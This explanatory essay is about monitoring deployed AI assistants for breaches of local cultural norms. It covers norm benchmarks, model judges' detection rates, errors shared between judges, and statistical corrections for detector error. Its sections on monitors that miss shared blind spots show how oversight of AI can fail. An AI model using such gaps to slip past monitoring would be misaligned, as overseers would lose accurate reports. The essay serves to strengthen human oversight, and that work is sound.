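There is a good case for following local custom by default. The people who live with a custom bear the consequences when someone breaks it. Many everyday norms also work only if everyone follows the same one, as the Australians who formed a line outside the Havana money exchange found. And a technology company has no special authority over local customs, such as how Egyptians eat dinner.

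The case for treating the majority view as correct is weaker when a custom harms someone who has little say in it. If most people surveyed in a society said that a man may beat his wife, a monitor that used their view as the standard would record an assistant's refusal to justify a beating as a mismatch. The advice also affects the wife, who may not share the majority's view.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out limits of this kind. The company wants its systems to reflect local norms and values, and is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, but some rules apply everywhere. It does not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence or persecution. In its own consumer products, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts.

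Rules like these settle the extreme cases but are less helpful with a family that expects an adult daughter to hand over her wages, which some daughters resent and others consider fair. It helps to ask who the custom burdens and whether that person could refuse. Monitors could also record separately whether an answer broke a local norm and whether following the norm would have hurt someone. A model's deliberate refusal to follow the norm would then not count as an error, and people from that society could still dispute it.

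### Cultural Compass

A record of mismatches is more useful if it includes the kind of norm the system broke. Cultural Compass, by Cheng and colleagues, classifies norms along six dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the Egyptian norm about leaving food.

| Dimension | What it records | Leaving food on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | The society or smaller group that has the norm | Egypt |
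| Situational context | Whether it holds generally or only in some situations | Meals at a host's home, perhaps not in restaurants |
| Interactional context | Whether it applies among people, between a person and an AI system, or both | Among people |
| Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language | Behaviour |
| Mode of articulation | A command or a description of what people do | A description |
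| Basis of adherence | Formal rules such as laws, or informal social pressure | Informal pressure |

The interactional context (whether a norm applies among people, between a person and an AI system, or both) matters most for deciding what to look for. A norm about restaurant manners applies only among people, because AI systems don't eat in restaurants. A Canadian norm against raising personal wealth, relationships or politics uninvited can apply in both contexts. An assistant could break it by encouraging a user to ask a new colleague about his salary, or by asking about the user's own salary.

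Cheng and colleagues also built a procedure for finding violations in open conversation:

1. They generate 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five kinds of scenario, each with and without the country's name. In some scenarios the user breaks the norm or tempts the AI system to break it. In a control scenario the norm is irrelevant.
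2. The tested model answers each prompt.
3. A second model, acting as a judge, picks the norms relevant to the prompt from a list.
4. A judge model then decides whether the answer violated any of them.

Monitoring a deployed system would need only the last two steps, because users supply the prompts. The researchers tried the whole procedure on three models from 2024 and 2025, using the norms in NormAd. The table shows the violation rates.

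| Model | Norms among people, no country named | Norms among people, country named | Norms for the AI system, no country named | Norms for the AI system, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models broke norms less often for Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than for Eastern ones such as China and South Korea. Naming the country led to a clear improvement only for Gemini, and only on norms among people. Naming it helped much more in the tests by Arif and colleagues, where the model had to recommend the right conduct. The judge in Cultural Compass counts a violation of a norm among people only if the answer encourages, validates or justifies breaking it. An answer that never mentions the custom can therefore pass, which leaves less room for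 improvement.

Cheng and colleagues present these rates as a demonstration, since no human experts checked the judges' verdicts and each model answered each prompt only once. The procedure also can't detect violations of norms missing from its list.

### Can a model spot a broken norm?

This kind of monitoring depends on the judge. In *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) wrote eight short exchanges between people from different countries and tested GPT-4o on them. Four of the exchanges contained a violation. Half of the eight concerned power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal power, and the other half concerned uncertainty avoidance, a preference for rules and stability.

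In one exchange, somebody from a country with high power distance asks another person for help making sure a presentation fits that person's vision. In the problematic version, the other person replies that this isn't necessary because "we really rely on you to come up with your own ideas". In the harmless version, the other person is happy to help.

The researchers produced 512 versions by varying the age, gender and nationality of both people, who were from Germany, India, Mexico or the United States. They prompted GPT-4o for a one-word answer on whether a cross-cultural violation had occurred.

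| Topic | Violations caught | Harmless exchanges wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 86 of 128 (67%) | 0 of 128 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 6 of 128 (5%) | 1 of 128 |
| Both | 92 of 256 (36%) | 1 of 256 |

GPT-4o was almost always right when it reported a violation, but it missed nearly two-thirds of all violations. Age and gender should have made no difference, yet it caught 47 percent of violations between two men and 31 percent between a man and a woman.

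GPT-4o caught none of the 32 violations between Indians and Mexicans. Weng and colleagues suggest that training data from Europe and North America may be responsible, but the result is weak evidence of a particular problem with these two countries. The pair appeared only in exchanges about uncertainty avoidance, where GPT-4o missed nearly everything. A detector with a 5 percent chance of catching each violation would miss all 32 about a fifth of the time.

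Some of the misses may be reasonable disagreements. The researchers used interviews and earlier studies to decide which replies were violations, and did not have people from the four countries rate the replies. One of the violations is telling a cautious colleague "You shouldn't be so worried about it", which many people would find merely brisk.

Asking GPT-4o again would not have helped. When the researchers ran four of the exchanges 20 times each without personal details, it gave the same answer at least 19 times for each, including one where it missed a violation.

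Newer models also miss much of what local people notice. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from Bangladesh, Indonesia, South Korea and the United States looked for cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers to everyday requests. For example, a story might use jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. An error counted only if everyone who checked it agreed. The best model judge caught 48 percent of the errors people found.

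The judges did worst when an answer left out something essential. The six best judges caught 19 to 31 percent of these omissions, compared with 38 to 69 percent of factual mistakes about a culture. Many of the errors in *JuICE* are not broken norms, but the finding matters for norms too, because an assistant can miss a norm without saying anything false. For example, it might help plan a visit and never mention that guests remove their shoes.

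Better instructions helped only a little. When the researchers gave one open model definitions and examples of the different errors, it caught 39 percent of them, up from 34, but 52 percent of its flags were correct, down from 60.

### Why a second model may miss the same mistakes

If a model recommends white lilies for a Japanese friend because it never learned what they signify in Japan, it will probably also approve another model's recommendation of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in questions with known answers. Models used as judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, so they overrated less accurate models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same risk for clinical text when the judge and the writer belong to the same model family, because they share much of their training data and have similar gaps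 in knowledge.

A detector from another company may make the same mistakes as the deployed model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, the four models came from three companies, but their accuracy across the 15 behaviours correlated at 0.79 to 0.90. A panel of these models could agree about reading newspapers on buses because they all make the same mistake.

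Planted test cases can reveal kinds of mismatch that a detector misses. People from a society write conversations that contain a mismatch they would recognise, and the developer mixes them with real conversations before running the detector. The detector's sensitivity is the share of planted mismatches it flags. The writers should also supply a harmless version of each case, such as the same conversation with a suitable bouquet in place of an unsuitable one, because otherwise a detector that flagged every mention of flowers would appear to work well.

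Planted cases cover only the mismatches that their writers thought of, so local raters should also read a random sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag. If neither the assistant nor the detector has learned a custom, and no writer thought to test for it, this sample may be the only way to find the mismatch.

### From flags to a true rate

Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 conversations contain a mismatch. A detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

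| | Mismatch | No mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 6.5 percent of conversations, more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of its flags are correct. Harmless conversations are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

A developer who knows the detector's error rates can work back to the true rate. The flags consist of real mismatches that the detector caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake, so

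flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the detector correctly leaves alone, here 95 percent. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the result is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, or 2 percent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges, estimating the error rates from answers that people have labelled.

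The correction estimates the rate of mismatches but does not identify them. To find all 160 real mismatches among the flagged conversations, local raters must read all 650, about four for each mismatch, which would take about 33 hours at three minutes each. The other 40 are among the 9,350 conversations that the detector passed, and a rater who read 500 of those at random would find about two. Measuring sensitivity with planted cases therefore takes much less reading, though they can't replace the random sample.

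When mismatches are rare, a small error in the measured specificity can greatly distort the estimate. If the developer measured the 5 percent rate of wrong flags on only 500 harmless conversations, chance could easily have shifted that figure by 2 percentage points in either direction. The estimated rate of mismatches could be anything from zero to more than 4 percent.

Reading the flags avoids this problem. If raters read all 650 and confirm 160 real mismatches, dividing 160 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimated total of 200, without using the specificity. They could instead read a random 200 of the flags, which would typically give an estimate of the true rate between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. Both methods depend on an accurate figure for sensitivity.

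### Why each region needs its own error rates

Suppose the developer uses the same detector in a second country, where mismatches also occur in 2 percent of conversations. There it catches only 40 percent of the mismatches and, as before, wrongly flags 5 percent of the other conversations, so it flags 570 conversations out of 10,000. If the developer reuses the first country's error rates, the formula gives (0.057 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 0.9 percent. The assistant appears to fit the second country better only because the detector misses more mismatches there.

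*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this happens when a developer reuses error rates across models instead of countries. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how informative a judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the assumed rates. In one comparison, using shared rates made the less accurate model look better, with high apparent confidence.

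*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows error rates to differ between parts of the data. For norms, the obvious way to divide the data is by language and region. Arabic speakers in Algeria and Saudi Arabia would need separate planted cases, since prompting in Arabic did not help models tell the two countries' norms apart.

Public bodies have shown that the reliability of model judges varies by language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a Singapore-led test of two open models in ten languages, which compared a model judge with human annotators. It concluded that people still had to oversee the judge, especially for subtle harms. The judge and the annotators differed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*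 (2026).

In the exercise, literal translations of prompts were not good enough, since even an English name left in a translated prompt could weaken a test. Most languages had few annotators, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Because human labels contain errors too, at least two local raters should rate each planted case.

Later tests covered agents, which act as well as talk. A summary from the UK AI Security Institute reports that model judges frequently disagreed with human annotators and could not yet reliably replace them. A monitor that reads only an agent's messages could also miss a mismatch in the agent's actions, such as ordering the clock for a friend in China.

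These tests cover matters such as crime, privacy and attempts to get round safeguards, so they provide methods for monitoring manners but no results on manners themselves. OpenAI's account of localization explains which rules a local version must keep, but it gives no figures on how often models break local norms. Problems with monitoring extend well beyond culture. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

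### What users tell a developer, and what they don't

Users can also notice mismatches that a detector misses. A correction such as "we don't open presents in front of guests here" is the most useful signal, because it includes the norm. One user may be wrong or speak for a small group, so local raters should check the correction before the developer changes anything. If they agree with it, the developer can turn it into a planted case.

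Complaints usually contain less information, and abandoned tasks contain even less. Someone who asks for help with a wedding invitation and stops halfway may have disliked the form of address, or may have stopped for an unrelated reason. If users of one language began abandoning more invitations but not more spreadsheets, that would be a better reason to have local raters read some of the conversations.

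Complaint rates are a poor way to compare how often mismatches occur in different societies, because people differ in how readily they complain. Suppose 2 percent of conversations in society A contain a mismatch, and one affected user in ten complains. In society B, 6 percent of conversations contain a mismatch, but only one affected user in a hundred complains. The developer receives 20 complaints per 10,000 conversations from A and 6 from B, although mismatches are three times as common in B.

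Politeness is one reason users may not voice their objections. Vij and colleagues observed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A user who follows the same norm might answer bad advice with "Thank you, I will think about it", and software that measures user satisfaction could count this as praise.

Distrust can also keep people from complaining. They may expect a foreign company to ignore their complaint, or fear that an employer or the authorities will see it. Other users never learn that anything went wrong. The student in Cairo, for example, finishes her plate and thanks her hosts, who are offended but say nothing.

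Developers can partly make up for missing complaints by asking a random sample of users a short private question, such as "Would people around you find this advice odd?" Polite users can object easily because the question is about other people's reactions. Some users will still decline to answer, so developers should compare the replies with local raters' judgments of similar conversations. Raters should read real conversations only with the users' permission, which may again leave out the most distrustful users.

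### Why the checks need repeating

Everyday norms change, though mostly slowly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared ratings from 2000–2003 with ratings from 2023–2024 in 22 societies. On a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, the average rating rose by 0.56 for crying, 0.48 for listening to music on headphones and 0.28 for eating. It fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, and listening to music on headphones did in 21.

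Theory did not correctly predict all of these changes. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but norms for it became stricter.

Models were mostly poor at estimating how norms had changed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* asked the same four models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. The next table compares estimated and measured changes across 120 scenarios, averaged over 26 societies. The last column shows how often each model got the direction of change right.

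| Model | Correlation, all scenarios | Correlation without headphones | Direction right, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 | 65% |

Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56 percent of the time, more often than three of the models. Apart from Gemini, the models captured little beyond the growing acceptance of headphones. Even allowing for differences between the people in the two surveys, a developer could not rely on these models to identify their own outdated norms.

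The largest shift, for crying, averages less than 0.03 points a year. Two surveys can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden, but new human ratings every few years would probably be enough for most behaviours, with earlier checks where users' corrections suggest a change. Norms for AI systems may need more frequent checks, since Cheng and colleagues expect these norms to shift as systems become more capable and people's expectations change.

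The system can change much faster than any society. A new version of the assistant may make different mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it judges. Developers should therefore rerun the planted cases whenever they replace the assistant or the detector.
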